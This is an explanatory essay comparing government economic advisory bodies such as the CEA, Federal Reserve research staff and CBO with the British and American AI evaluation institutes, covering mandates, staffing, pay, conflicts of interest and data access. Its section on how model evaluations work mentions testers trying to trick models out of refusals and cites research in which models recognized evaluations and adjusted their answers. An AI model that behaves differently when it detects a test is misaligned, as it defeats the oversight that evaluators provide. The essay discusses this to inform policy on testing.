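# Government economic advisory bodies as a model for AI evaluation bodies

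## What economic advisers, central bank researchers and AI evaluators do

Government economic advisory bodies employ professional economists to forecast the economy and judge policies for the people who make them. The best known is the US Council of Economic Advisers (CEA), a three-member body that Congress created in 1946 and placed close to the President. The largest are the research staffs of central banks, especially the Federal Reserve's. Since 2023, governments have also been building AI evaluation bodies, which test advanced AI models for dangerous abilities and weak safeguards. These include Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

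Politicians need both economic advisory offices and AI evaluation offices because they have to act on technical questions they cannot judge for themselves. The economic offices started nearly eighty years earlier and have tried many ways of hiring specialists, obtaining data and publishing unwelcome findings. Some of these methods failed. The question is which features of their design would also work for offices that test AI models, and which work only for economics.

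### Advising, briefing, estimating and regulating

The CEA advises the President, and its chair reports directly to the President. It has no regulatory authority, and a President can ignore its advice or stop asking for it. Its influence depends on how useful the President and other senior officials find it, according to a history it wrote for its 70th anniversary (Council of Economic Advisers, 2016).

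Federal Reserve staff economists have a more captive audience in the Federal Open Market Committee (FOMC), the governors and regional bank presidents who set US interest rates. Before each of the committee's eight scheduled meetings a year, the staff write a forecast and estimate how different interest-rate paths would affect inflation and employment. Only committee members vote, but they cannot put off the subject the staff brief them on, because leaving rates unchanged is also a decision.

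The Congressional Budget Office (CBO), founded in 1974, gives Congress estimates of what bills will cost. It makes no recommendations, but a high estimate can still hurt a bill because Congress's budget rules refer to the CBO's numbers.

A regulator can give orders. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) compares six arrangements for governing AI and takes the US Food and Drug Administration as the strong case. The FDA can recall an AI-enabled medical device, require a new label or withdraw permission to sell it. None of the economic bodies described above has comparable power over a bank or a finance ministry.

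Other countries divide these roles differently. Germany's Council of Economic Experts makes independent recommendations but takes no part in day-to-day government decisions. The Dutch CPB, a forecasting bureau founded in 1945, also estimates the cost of political parties' election programmes if the parties ask. Britain's Office for Budget Responsibility, which began work in 2010, is a fiscal council, a public body that forecasts or checks government finances independently of the finance ministry.

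### The Employment Act of 1946

The CEA grew out of a bill with much broader aims. In January 1945 Senator James Murray introduced a Full Employment Act, which would have made the federal government responsible for ensuring that anyone who wanted a job could find one. Each year the President would prepare a National Production and Employment Budget, estimating the size of the labor force and the investment that governments and private firms were planning. If that investment fell short of what full employment required, the President would have to draw up programs to close the gap. A joint committee of Congress would then review the budget.

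The House of Representatives rejected nearly all of this. Its substitute dropped the federal responsibility for full employment, the right to employment opportunity and the employment budget. It added a council of three economists, each paid $15,000 a year, who would send the President recommendations whenever inflation or unemployment threatened, consult economic groups, and report on economic trends every quarter and every year.

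Negotiators from the two chambers agreed on a compromise, which President Truman signed on February 20, 1946. It replaced "full employment" with "maximum employment, production and purchasing power," and the employment budget with an annual Economic Report of the President. It kept most of the language on the council from the House bill, the weaker of the two. Congress gave the government economic advisers without binding it to a result.

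Congress also chose three advisers instead of one, and gave them little money, partly because it worried about an overreaching executive after the Roosevelt years. Under Truman, the chair and the other two members in effect had one vote each, and they disagreed over policy. *The Role of the Council of Economic Advisers* (Steelman, 2017) describes how hard this made it to give the President coordinated advice. It was unclear whether the CEA would outlast Truman's presidency, but it continued under Eisenhower with a new structure that put the chair, Arthur Burns, in charge.

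The law left the Council of Economic Advisers (CEA) one fixed duty, to help prepare the annual Economic Report, and most of its other work is a matter of custom. The CEA chairs the "Troika," the process in which it, the Treasury and the Office of Management and Budget produce the forecasts behind the President's budget. It comments on regulation in health, labor and the environment. It also helps to advance the President's agenda, which it lists as one of its functions alongside gathering and interpreting economic data. Its recruitment notices show that its small staff consists largely of economists on leave from universities and agencies, most of them for about a year.

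This modest design has lasted. Roger Porter, a scholar of the presidency, counted nearly 50 units that had been part of the Executive Office of the President since 1939, and the CEA was one of 11 still there in 1997. Porter and Glenn Hubbard, a former CEA chair, partly attribute its survival to its small size, professional reputation and lack of operational duties. Both men had worked in the White House as economic advisers, so they are sympathetic to the CEA, but the count doesn't depend on their opinion of it.

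### The Federal Reserve's research staff

The Federal Reserve's research staff predates the CEA. It took shape in Washington in the early 1920s, when much of its work was compiling figures on production and credit that nobody else collected. Since Congress gave the FOMC its modern form in 1935, the staff has had a single committee to brief. In the 1960s, staff economists and university colleagues built one of the first large statistical models of the US economy, and forecasting with such models became a central part of the work. The twelve regional Reserve Banks also run their own research departments. The Federal Reserve now employs hundreds of economists with doctorates, while the CEA has a few dozen people in total. Many Federal Reserve economists spend their careers there, and they publish academic research as well as writing confidential briefings.

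### The British and American AI evaluation bodies

Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, announced Britain's AI Safety Institute on 26 October 2023. In the *Prime Minister's speech on AI* (2023), he asked how anyone could write sensible laws for something nobody yet fully understood. He offered expertise inside government instead of legislation, somewhat like the bargain of 1946. The government had already put £100 million into an AI taskforce. The new institute's founding document, *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, assigned it to study the safety and security of the most advanced AI systems, including open-source ones.

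In February 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Kyle told the UK Parliament that the new name better reflected what the staff had always worked on, and that their work did not centre on freedom of speech or on deciding what counts as bias. Rost is more critical, counting two shifts of mandate in 15 months that left bias, discrimination and broader social harms outside the institute's scope. The research program partly supports Kyle's account, because it still includes safety work. Alongside research on cyberattacks and safeguards against misuse, the institute lists alignment (whether AI systems behave as their makers intend), control of systems that do not, and how AI could sway people's views.

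The institute has over 100 technical staff and reported funding of £66 million a year. The Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026), announced on 22 July, moved it from the science and technology department to the Cabinet Office. The department's other functions went to other ministries. The institute is now closer to the prime minister. Its directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, addressed a public letter to the prime minister in November.

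The American body has had three names. It began in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute, inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency. In June 2025, according to the EA Crux Project's *US AISI*, it became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The present name, CAISSI, appeared in fall 2026. Around the same time, an executive order directed the executive branch to use "Super Intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence" (Open Magazine, *Trump Announces ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to Coordinate US AI Policy*, 2026), so "SI" in CAISSI's documents means AI.

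Its mandate changed more than the British one. A March briefing by NIST (2026) listed five focus areas for the center: spreading AI through the US economy, shaping the international environment so that others adopt American AI, tracking competition with China, supporting secure deployment, and protecting US AI from adversaries. The current mandate, in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, does give testing a prominent place. The center is to sign voluntary agreements with developers and lead unclassified evaluations of abilities that could threaten national security, with a focus on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. It is also to examine foreign systems for backdoors and other covert behavior. But it is also industry's main point of contact in government, and it is to guard American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary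 regulation" abroad. Guarding companies against regulation is an advocate's job, and an odd one to give the people who test those companies' products. The CEA has had a similar mix of roles since 1946, though it does not inspect anyone.

CAISSI is also in some trouble. In early November 2026, the Associated Press reported that it had a $10 million budget and no permanent leader, and had stopped publishing its research (ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, 2026).

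Unlike either of them, the EU AI Office is a regulator. It is part of the European Commission, and the EU's AI Act gives it powers to demand information from makers of general-purpose models and to evaluate the models itself. Below it is a network of national authorities that Rost found badly behind schedule, with only three of 27 member states having named both of the required authorities by early 2025.

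### What a model evaluation consists of

A model evaluation is an experiment. Testers give an AI model tasks that stand in for a real harm, count how often it succeeds, and compare the result with some benchmark. The details vary by risk, but the work usually runs like this:

1. Choose the risk. "Could this model help someone break into a computer network?" is a question that testers can turn into tasks. "Is this model safe?" is not.

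2. Get the model. Some models are open-weight, which means that anyone can download and run them, so the testers need nobody's permission. NIST lists an April 2026 evaluation of one of these, the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro. For a closed model the developer has to grant access. Permission to test before the public can use the model is called pre-release access.

3. Build the tasks. In July 2026 the British and American bodies jointly tested Kimi K3, a Chinese model. One benchmark in NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), ExploitBench, starts with a software flaw and measures whether the model can develop a complete, working attack from it.

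4. Run the model, usually with the tools that a real attacker would have, such as a command line, and usually more than once per task, because the same model can succeed on one attempt and fail on the next. UK AISI wrote software for this called Inspect and gives it away.

5. Score the attempts and work out the uncertainty.

6. Compare. A success rate means little alone, so testers set it beside other models or beside people.

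7. Test the safeguards. A model may be able to do something dangerous but refuse when asked, and so testers try to talk or trick it out of refusing.

8. Report to the developer, to the government and sometimes to the public.

The fifth step is to estimate the statistical uncertainty, which limits how much a single score can prove. Suppose a model solves 80 of 200 tasks, a success rate of 40%. If the tasks are independent, the standard error is the square root of 0.4 × 0.6 / 200, or about 3.5 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval extends roughly twice that far on either side, from 33% to 47%. A rival model that scored 44% on the same test might be better, or it might have scored higher by chance. The Kimi K3 results include error bars of this kind.

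Policymakers are often most interested in the comparisons. The AI Security Institute tested leading open-weight and closed models on cyber tasks and found that two recent open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as the best closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. Ministers can use this gap to estimate how long a dangerous ability stays with a few companies before anybody can download it.

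Evaluators use a different method, the uplift study, for comparisons with people. One group attempts a task with the model's help and another attempts it without, and the difference between their results is the model's contribution. CAISSI's draft guide to these studies is open for public comment until February 2027.

A good evaluation can show that a model has an ability, but it cannot prove that the ability is absent, which is usually what a government wants to know before a release. If a model writes a working attack, it clearly can, but if it fails, it may lack the ability, the testers may have given it poor instructions or too little time, or it may have recognized the test. Rost cites research in which models recognized evaluations with up to 80% accuracy and adjusted their answers.

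### No power to stop a release

Neither body can block a model, whatever it finds. The American position rests on the White House's executive order of June 2, 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It told agencies to design a voluntary framework under which developers can give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before other "trusted partners" get them. The order expressly creates no authority for mandatory licensing or preclearance. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence agency, decides which models count as "covered," using classified tests of cyber ability. The order gives NIST's director a consulting role in setting up the system and does not mention CAISSI. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu objects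 that the NSA both sets the standard and decides who meets it, with nobody outside the agency to catch errors.

UK AISI has no statutory basis. Rost found that, as of early 2026, it could not compel a company to disclose anything, require changes to a model or prevent a release. When a member of the House of Lords asked in October 2025 whether the institute would gain binding regulatory functions, the minister replied that existing regulators should oversee most AI systems at the point of use (Parallel Parliament, *AI Security Institute*, 2025). Access to models is voluntary, and the American company Anthropic has since withheld its latest model from the institute, according to a Financial Times report relayed in AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*. By October 2026 the minister for AI had promised to legislate "wherever necessary" (Narayan, *Building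 a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, 2026), but this promise gives the institute no new powers.

Both bodies therefore belong with the advisers, and in one respect they are worse placed than the CEA. If the CEA persuades the President, he or she can send Congress a bill or drop one. If UK AISI persuades a British minister that a model is dangerous, the minister has no law made for the purpose and would have to ask the company to act. However, the institute also has an audience in developers, who can act on its findings at once if they choose, and the CEA has no real equivalent.

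### Expertise, independence and influence

People who argue about expert bodies tend to conflate expertise, independence and influence. Expertise is the ability to get the analysis right when others could not. Independence means reaching and stating findings without political or industry direction. Influence means that the analysis changes decisions.

Formal independence is protection in law through fixed terms, separate funding, or a rule of removal for cause, which lets a government dismiss an official only for stated reasons such as misconduct. Actual independence is how free the body is in practice. A body with strong legal protection can still soften its findings to please a minister, and a government may leave a body with no such protection alone for years.

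Truman's Council of Economic Advisers had expertise but little independence or influence. The law required its members to be "exceptionally qualified," but the President could dismiss them at will, and their disagreements made it harder to give the coordinated advice that might have given them influence.

Expertise and independence are easily confused in AI policy too. When Peter Kyle announced the British institute's new name in Munich, he said its staff were scientists, "not politicians – nor should they be" (*Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*). That is a claim about expertise, but it is easy to hear as one about independence. Kyle, a politician, had just changed the institute's name and was explaining which subjects its scientists did not study. After the move to the Cabinet Office, being closer to the prime minister may make it easier for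 the institute to get a hearing but harder to say something unwelcome. A design feature that worked for economists may have given them only one of expertise, independence and a hearing, and sometimes weakened another.

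## Recruiting experts and keeping them

Most economists who join the CEA plan to leave within a year or two, while an economist who joins the Federal Reserve's research staff may stay for thirty years. Both offices attract people who could earn a good living elsewhere, but they differ in how much they lose when someone leaves and in whose good opinion the staff need while there.

### Professors on loan to the CEA

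Almost all of the CEA's first staff, under Truman, were career government economists. Arthur Burns, who chaired the council under Eisenhower, turned to universities, partly because he had few other options, according to the Council of Economic Advisers. He needed economists who had no close ties to earlier administrations, would work for Eisenhower, and would stay in Washington during Senator McCarthy's investigations. Universities could spare people for a while. Burns also hoped that professors would make the council look less political than it had under Truman.

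Economists on leave still make up most of the staff of the Council of Economic Advisers (CEA), along with graduate students and some recent college graduates. A professor gives up a year or two of research but keeps the university job. Sometimes the university limits the length of the leave. Martin Feldstein, who chaired the CEA under Reagan, served for two years because Harvard allowed no more. He said the job gave him a "crash course" in subjects from exchange rates to financial regulation, and in how politics works inside an administration.

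Feldstein hired both Democrats and Republicans, among them Larry Summers, Paul Krugman and Greg Mankiw, who later chaired the CEA himself. The White House personnel office was surprised to learn some of their politics but left the appointments alone, perhaps partly because a one-year junior post isn't worth much as patronage.

Joseph Stiglitz, who chaired the CEA under Clinton, called economists who serve briefly in government "citizen-bureaucrats." Because they will soon be back among their colleagues, they have a reason to avoid advice that other economists would find indefensible. Feldstein, who also chaired the CEA, suspected that economists from the cabinet departments argued for their department's position in meetings instead of their own. Both men rely only on their own observations, and both ran the body in question. Stiglitz's argument is still plausible for economists who intend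 to go back, but it is weaker for those who hope for a bigger job in government.

Because the professors a government borrows care about their reputation, their advice also shifts with the prevailing views of their profession. The CEA supported antitrust policy under Eisenhower, Kennedy, Nixon and Ford, but its support faded in the 1980s as economists changed their minds.

The Council of Economic Advisers (CEA) loses some knowledge of government whenever someone leaves. By its own account, it has little institutional memory, and newcomers often know little about how federal programs work or how officials reach decisions. It relies on a few career employees for the memory it does have, and by custom the rest of the staff stay through the first summer of a new administration. Turnover also makes long-range work harder, because an economist on a one-year leave would be poorly suited to it. Herbert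 Stein, who chaired the CEA under Nixon, thought it became too absorbed in immediate problems and suggested assigning part of the staff to think about the economy 25 years ahead.

Former staff can still help an advisory body after they leave. When Congress debated in 1995 whether to keep funding the CEA, every active Republican ex-chair defended it, and so did Democratic economists who had served there.

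### A research career at the Federal Reserve

The Federal Reserve Board in Washington employs more than 500 researchers, including over 400 economists with doctorates, according to its *Meet the Researchers*. Axios' *Black economists make up only 1.5% of Fed staff* (2022) reported 945 economists across the whole system, including the twelve regional Reserve Banks.

Many economists apply to the Federal Reserve Board straight from doctoral programs, when they could apply for university posts. They give up the prospect of tenure and the freedom to spend all their research time on their own questions. In the Board's *Guiding the Nation's Economy*, a recruitment page from around 2009, the economist Geng Li described the work as "a balance of policy work, current analysis, and independent research." The Board offers its economists data, computing, research assistants and regular visiting speakers,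 and they publish on subjects well beyond monetary policy.

Federal Reserve economists are also well paid. The Federal Reserve funds itself and sets its own salaries, outside the ordinary federal scale. The New York Fed advertised a salary of $170,000 to $280,000 for an *Economist* post that the job board classed as entry level. In a comparison of the Federal Reserve's spending with that of other agencies, the Mercatus Center, a free-market research group, calculated that inflation-adjusted salaries of Board employees rose 67% from 2007 to 2024, while those at other major agencies hardly changed. This growth in pay helps to explain why economists stay.

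Research time keeps economists content, and the papers they publish keep them employable elsewhere. Karen Dynan spent 17 years on the Fed's staff, was later chief economist at the Treasury, and is now a professor at Harvard, according to Reuters' *Who is on Fed chief Warsh's review taskforces?* (2026). Someone with options like these risks less by disagreeing with a superior. A publication record therefore gives career economists some of the protection that economists at the CEA get from having a university post to return to.

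Even so, career staff have to please the same people for a long time. Senior staff, who answer to the chair, decide who gets promoted. An economist who falls out with the boss has to live with it for a few months at the CEA, but could have to for twenty years at the Federal Reserve.

### Turnover in an office of 100

If a fixed share *q* of the staff leaves each year, the average stay is 1/*q* years, and an office of 100 must hire 100 × *q* people a year to stay the same size. The share of staff with at least five years' service settles at (1 − *q*)⁵.

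| Share leaving each year | Average stay | Hires needed each year | Staff with five years' service or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| One third | 3 years | 33 | 13 |
| 10% | 10 years | 10 | 59 |

If a newcomer needs six months to become useful, an office of 100 people that replaces a third of them each year spends about 17 person-years annually on learning. An office of the same size that replaces a tenth spends five. The first office does the work of 83 people and would need a staff of about 114 to match the second, which does the work of 95. These figures leave out the time experienced staff spend on interviews and training.

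The CEA's turnover is higher than in either example, but it does less harm than the rate alone would suggest. Recruits already know economics, which is what the CEA hired them for, and only have to learn about government. The same turnover would do much more harm to an office that has to teach its central skill on the job.

Low turnover also makes the office slower to adapt when the field changes and it needs people with different training. If 10% of staff leave each year, the office will have replaced only 41 of the original 100 after five years, compared with 87 if a third leave each year. The Federal Reserve addresses this by giving its economists time to retrain themselves through research, which works only if they use the time that way.

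### Kevin Warsh and the permanent staff

Long careers do not protect staff from a new chair who thinks they are part of the problem. Kevin Warsh, a Federal Reserve governor from 2006 to 2011, said in a 2025 interview that the Fed still had a lot of talent "but there's also plenty of deadwood." Later that year he said that changing the Fed was "about breaking some heads." The Washington Examiner's *‘Deadwood’: Warsh would shake up Fed staffing* collected these remarks after President Trump nominated him as chair.

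Aaron Klein of the Brookings Institution told the paper that the Board's staff report to the chair, who has a lot of authority over how many there are and who leads them. Klein thought Warsh could certainly replace senior officials and could also make deep cuts, but that outsiders who call for smaller government tend to discover they need most of the staff. The regional Reserve Banks are harder to reshuffle because their own presidents run them. A chair also has significant influence over what the Board's staff research, according to Oxford Economics' *Can Fed's new chair Warsh pull off a Greenspan?* (2026). Warsh's authority over the Board itself is less clear. In *Who really controls the Fed board?*, Williams (2026) saw the potential for a power struggle, because few explicit rules cover how the Board governs itself and Warsh's predecessor, Jerome Powell, has stayed on as a governor.

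Since taking office in May 2026, Warsh has been milder than his interviews suggested. Reuters' *Warsh pledges to follow best of Fed's traditions* (2026) reported that his first memo to the staff promised to follow "the best of the Fed's traditions." He brought in two conservative policy analysts as advisers, and then two longtime staff economists, Daniel Covitz and Eric Engstrom. Covitz has been at the Federal Reserve for nearly 30 years. Quartz (2026) noted that both men would keep their posts in the research divisions. In August, Axios' *How Kevin Warsh is rewiring the Fed* (2026) quoted people who had worked with Warsh describing him as pragmatic and collegial. He was encouraging staff to be more adventurous with AI, and dozens of them were testing in a virtual sandbox whether it could produce better data and analysis.

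No cut to the research divisions has been widely reported since Warsh arrived. The only known plan to shrink the staff is Powell's, from May 2025, to cut it by 10% over a couple of years. Before the nomination, people familiar with Warsh's thinking told Nicolaci da Costa, in *Regional Fed Banks Could Face Revamp Under Warsh*, that he might have each Reserve Bank specialize in particular areas of research. A separate proposal to streamline operations, described in The Washington Post's *Waller’s push to shake up Fed stirs fears over regional autonomy* (2026), raised alarm about the regional banks' independence.

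So far the main change for the staff is that outsiders are reviewing their methods. Internal analysis drove the Federal Reserve's recent reviews of itself, but in July 2026 Warsh named 15 outsiders to lead five task forces, with staff assisting, on communications, the balance sheet, data, productivity and jobs, and inflation. The most consequential recommendations would probably still need the approval of Warsh's colleagues, according to Reuters' *Fed's Warsh taps broad group of Fed outsiders to oversee review* (2026). The leaders include Dynan and Mankiw, so both staffing systems have an alumnus on the panels. Warsh hoped for recommendations by the end of the year, and the productivity group held a conference in November.

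Reactions among economists were mixed. An opinion piece on FXStreet (2026) argued that the task forces were disrespectful to the staff and could badly damage morale. In the Washington Examiner's *Warsh's task forces are set to transform the Fed* (2026), Steve Kamin, who worked at the Federal Reserve for over three decades, doubted that the data group would find much. He asked whether anyone thought that hundreds of economists had failed to analyze every source they could think of.

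Paula Tkac, research director at the Atlanta Reserve Bank, was more welcoming of the new data, saying in Reuters' *Warsh brings a skinny Fed approach to a complex, information-hungry world* (2026) that there had to be something to learn from all of it. But Federal Reserve researchers had already seen some promising new data sets become less useful over time during the pandemic. An office that replaced a third of its staff every year would have few people left who remembered that.

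### Whether long careers make people think alike

The more serious complaint is that career staff come to share the same blind spots. Senior economists choose the juniors and promote those whose work they respect, which tends to be work like their own. People who disagree may leave early or never apply. The worry extends beyond Warsh's allies. Peter Conti-Brown, a legal scholar of the central bank, discussed insider status and length of tenure under the heading of groupthink in *Restoring the Promise of Federal Reserve Governance* (2019).

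Critics on the right see a political slant among the Federal Reserve's staff. Stephen Moore, a former Trump adviser, told the Washington Examiner that the staff were "all Keynesians" who had produced 9% inflation. The television host Larry Kudlow pointed out to Warsh that 92% of staff political donations in 2024 went to Democrats. Others have complained about a lack of racial diversity. When the Federal Reserve first published figures on the race of its economists, in 2022, only 14 of the 945 identified as Black alone. Lawmakers and think tanks were already calling for a wider range of perspectives.

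Uniform thinking would matter more if the staff also dominated the committee they brief. Judy Shelton, whom Trump once nominated to the Board, thinks they do. She concluded from the FOMC's transcripts and minutes that the staff lead it "around by the nose."

Defenders of the staff have some good replies. Donations show the politics of only the people who donate, and they are weak evidence about how the staff forecast inflation. Federal Reserve economists work in thirteen separate institutions and send their papers to journals where outsiders referee them. Even Warsh, who said that some staff needed to adjust their thinking, picked two veterans to advise him.

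Short stays don't solve the problem either. Laura Tyson, Clinton's first CEA chair, recalled that her council's growth forecasts followed the consensus among economists, and that the economy then outperformed them by a wide margin for years. Her staff were on short loans from universities and agencies, and they made the same mistake as nearly everyone else. Rotation guards against staff becoming loyal to the institution's habits, but it can't bring in views that the profession lacks. The case against long careers would be stronger if critics could show that career economists err in the same direction more often than outsiders do, which they can't do with figures on donations and race.

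### Pay at the AI evaluation bodies

AI evaluation bodies have to recruit from a much smaller pool than the economic bodies, and they face fierce competition for it. *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* (Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, 2026) describes people who can test frontier models in a scientifically valid way as the scarcest resource after access to the models, and says this expertise has increasingly moved into private firms. Nguyen was the NSA's chief AI officer and Tabassi was NIST's chief AI adviser, so both have seen the problem from inside government.

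UK AISI has tried to get around civil-service pay limits by adding a special allowance to ordinary pay. Its 2025 advertisements for technical staff offered £65,000 to £145,000, roughly half of which was the allowance. American AI companies were then advertising research jobs at $300,000 or more, excluding shares, while the ordinary US federal pay scale stopped at $195,200. A Federal Reserve economist who earns less than a colleague in finance can accept the difference, partly because economists there usually compare their pay with that of professors, whereas AI evaluators compare theirs with that of friends at OpenAI.

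The two governments face different constraints. A hundred people at the top British rate would cost £14.5 million a year in salaries, less than a quarter of UK AISI's reported funding of £66 million. Even with computing, research grants and other staff to pay for, the institute could probably afford higher salaries for a few people it badly wanted. The obstacle is more likely the reluctance of any government to pay a tester as much as the prime minister. The American center has less money. If it spent its whole $10 million budget on salaries at the New York Reserve Bank's advertised rates, it could hire between 36 and 59 people and would have nothing left for computing.

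Both bodies have nevertheless recruited some prominent researchers. The British institute hired Geoffrey Irving, who had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, as chief scientist, and Jade Leung, who came from OpenAI, became its chief technology officer. Paul Christiano, once a leading alignment researcher at OpenAI, became head of AI safety at the American institute in 2024. These people were evidently willing to earn less for work they thought important. That willingness helps public bodies recruit, but it is hard to find hundreds of qualified people who share it.

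Losing an expert probably harms an AI evaluation body more than it harms the CEA. Universities teach economics to thousands of people a year, but few places teach anyone how to build a realistic cyberattack test and get a model to perform as well as it can on it. Much of that knowledge is inside the testing teams and the AI companies. But methods for testing AI go out of date faster than methods for estimating unemployment, so a tester who hasn't worked with the newest models for five years may not be worth keeping at any salary.

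### Where evaluators go next

A CEA economist's next employer is usually a university, which has no stake in whether the President's tax plan looks good. AI has no comparably large group of independent employers. Universities employ AI researchers, but they rarely have the computing power or access to unreleased models that AI companies have, and they also lose researchers to those companies. Even economists, who a generation ago might have spent a year at the CEA, now take leave to work at AI companies. Charles Jones, a Stanford professor on Warsh's productivity task force, is on leave at Anthropic, according to the Washington Examiner's *Academics and CEOs dominate Fed advisory boards*.

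Testers have some places to work other than the leading AI developers. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) lists 28 affiliations, including universities, think tanks and nonprofit testing groups such as METR, none of which is a leading AI developer. A paper on independent auditing would naturally attract independent authors, so the list is little evidence of where most testers work. But it shows that people can have a career in the field without joining a company that the government tests. Many of these groups still depend on the developers for access to models.

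People also move to the companies. Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the American institute, left in February 2025 and later joined Anthropic. There is no suggestion that she did anything improper, and such moves can be useful because they bring companies people who take testing seriously. The worry is how the prospect of such jobs affects the testers who stay. A tester who hopes to work for a developer in two years has a reason not to embarrass it, especially since there are only a handful of leading developers and offending one rules out a large part of the job market. But the same tester also has a reason to find impressive flaws in the developer's models, which is a good way to get noticed. It is hard to tell in advance which motive will be stronger.

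Existing conflict-of-interest rules cover part of this problem. US criminal law forbids officials from working on matters that affect a company they are negotiating a job with, and it permanently bars former officials from representing a new employer before the government on specific matters they handled. It does not generally stop testers from joining a company whose systems they tested. Britain's rules on business appointments let the government impose a waiting period or other conditions on former civil servants for up to two years.

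The Federal Reserve has a stricter rule for its senior bank examiners, who may not work for a bank they supervised until a year after they leave the Fed. Congress did not apply this rule to the Fed's research economists, since an economist who forecasts inflation has no single firm to please. By that reasoning, AI testers, who judge particular companies' models, need rules closer to those for bank examiners, even if they are researchers by training and temperament.

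Brundage and colleagues would go further for private auditors, with disclosure of financial ties and cooling-off periods for people moving in either direction. A cooling-off period after leaving makes the job less attractive, because a year away from frontier AI is a long time, and a government would probably have to pay people while they waited. One before joining is harder to accept, since a strict one would have delayed hires like Irving and Leung, who were valuable because they had just come from the companies. A public body could instead let such people start at once but keep them away from tests of their former employer's models. A body with a hundred technical staff could manage this, but it would be much harder with only twenty.

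Nguyen and colleagues want evaluation to become "a profession rather than a waystation to frontier company employment." They propose stable careers, conflict-of-interest rules, and scholarships that require years of government service in return, an arrangement US intelligence agencies use to compete with private pay. They would also accept technical staff on loan from the companies to help build shared testing tools, but other institutions would run the evaluations. This is close to the Federal Reserve's system but lacks its funding. Scholarships will take years to produce experienced testers, and until then the companies will remain the main source of recruits.

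## Getting the data, and getting the models

Government agencies have already published most of the figures that an economist at the CEA needs. A tester at UK AISI can download open-weight models right away, but needs a company's permission to see anything unreleased. Economic bodies get their information through law and long-standing practice, while AI evaluation bodies get most of theirs through voluntary agreements.

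### Where economists get their figures

Separate agencies produce most of the statistics that economic advisers use. In the United States the Bureau of Labor Statistics measures employment and prices, the Bureau of Economic Analysis calculates GDP, and the Census Bureau surveys businesses and households. They publish on dates fixed in advance and give no policy advice. The law requires businesses to answer the Census Bureau's economic census, held every five years, but many of the monthly surveys are voluntary. Because the agencies are separate, advisers can't easily change a number they dislike, though President Trump dismissed the head of the Bureau of Labor Statistics in August 2025.

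The CEA has no power to demand information. The Employment Act requires it to gather "timely and authoritative information" and to use what other agencies have already collected, to avoid duplicating their work. But under a 1985 directive from the Office of Management and Budget, statistical agencies send the main economic indicators to the President through the CEA's chair before the public sees them. The monthly jobs figures usually arrive the afternoon before their release. Officials may not comment publicly until some time after publication, which the 1985 directive set at one hour. In June 2018 President Trump, who had heard the jobs figures the previous evening, tweeted 69 minutes before their release that he was looking forward to them, and traders correctly guessed that they were good.

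Section 11 of the Federal Reserve Act lets the Federal Reserve Board examine member banks and require "such statements and reports as it may deem necessary." A 1980 amendment also lets the Board require other deposit-taking institutions to report their assets and liabilities. Banks that report late or inaccurately face daily fines. A large bank that knowingly files a false report can be fined up to $1 million a day, before adjustment for inflation.

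The Board's economists can therefore study data that outsiders cannot get on their own. The largest banks send the Federal Reserve detailed records of individual loans for its annual stress tests, which estimate whether the banks could survive a severe recession. Federal Reserve researchers can apply to use these records, but a professor elsewhere usually needs a coauthor on the staff.

Section 201(d) of the CBO's founding law of 1974 lets the director get data directly from executive departments and agencies. They "shall furnish" any available material that the director, rather than the agency, considers necessary. But an agency need not produce figures it doesn't have, or material whose disclosure would break another law. The section also provides no penalty for refusing. If an agency stalls, the CBO's best recourse is to complain to the congressional committees that write the agency's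 budget.

Britain's Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR) has a similar right under section 9 of the Budget Responsibility and National Audit Act 2011. It may access "at any reasonable time" all government information that it reasonably needs for its forecasts, and it can require officials to explain that information. The right to an explanation is useful because a ministry's spreadsheet can be hard to interpret without the person who built it.

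### When officials hold figures back

The exception for other laws caused the CBO trouble for decades. The Privacy Act, also from 1974, restricts the sharing of records about individuals, and its list of permitted recipients included Congress's auditors but not the CBO. Some agencies therefore delayed or refused the CBO's requests for these records, or released them only after long negotiations. Congress added the CBO to the list in 2024.

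In a more notorious case, an official kept an estimate from Congress itself. In 2003 Richard Foster, the chief actuary of the agency that runs Medicare, expected a proposed drug benefit to cost well over $500 billion over ten years. The CBO's estimate was $395 billion, and some members of Congress had said they would not vote for more than $400 billion. The agency's head, Thomas Scully, threatened to fire Foster if he answered lawmakers' questions. The bill passed, and two months later the administration released its own estimate of $534 billion. In 2004 Congress's auditors concluded that the government had paid Scully's salary unlawfully during the gag and should recover it. The CBO stood by its lower number, so Foster's figures might not have changed its estimate, but members would have seen both before voting.

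The OBR had a strong right of access to information, but it could not request a figure it did not know existed. When the OBR prepared its forecast for the March 2024 budget, the Treasury knew of £9.5 billion in net pressures on departments' spending plans and did not mention them. The OBR's review that October concluded that its forecast would have been materially different had it known. The Treasury accepted the review's recommendations, which included routinely sharing more detail on spending pressures.

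### Secrecy in exchange for access

Agencies and banks share sensitive data more readily when the people receiving it face serious consequences for leaking it. CBO staff must follow the confidentiality rules of the agency that supplied the data, and they face that agency's penalties for breaking them. An employee who discloses tax records, or survey answers that a statistical agency collected under a promise of confidentiality, can go to prison for up to five years. The Federal Reserve treats what it learns in bank examinations as its own property, and even the examined bank may not publish it freely.

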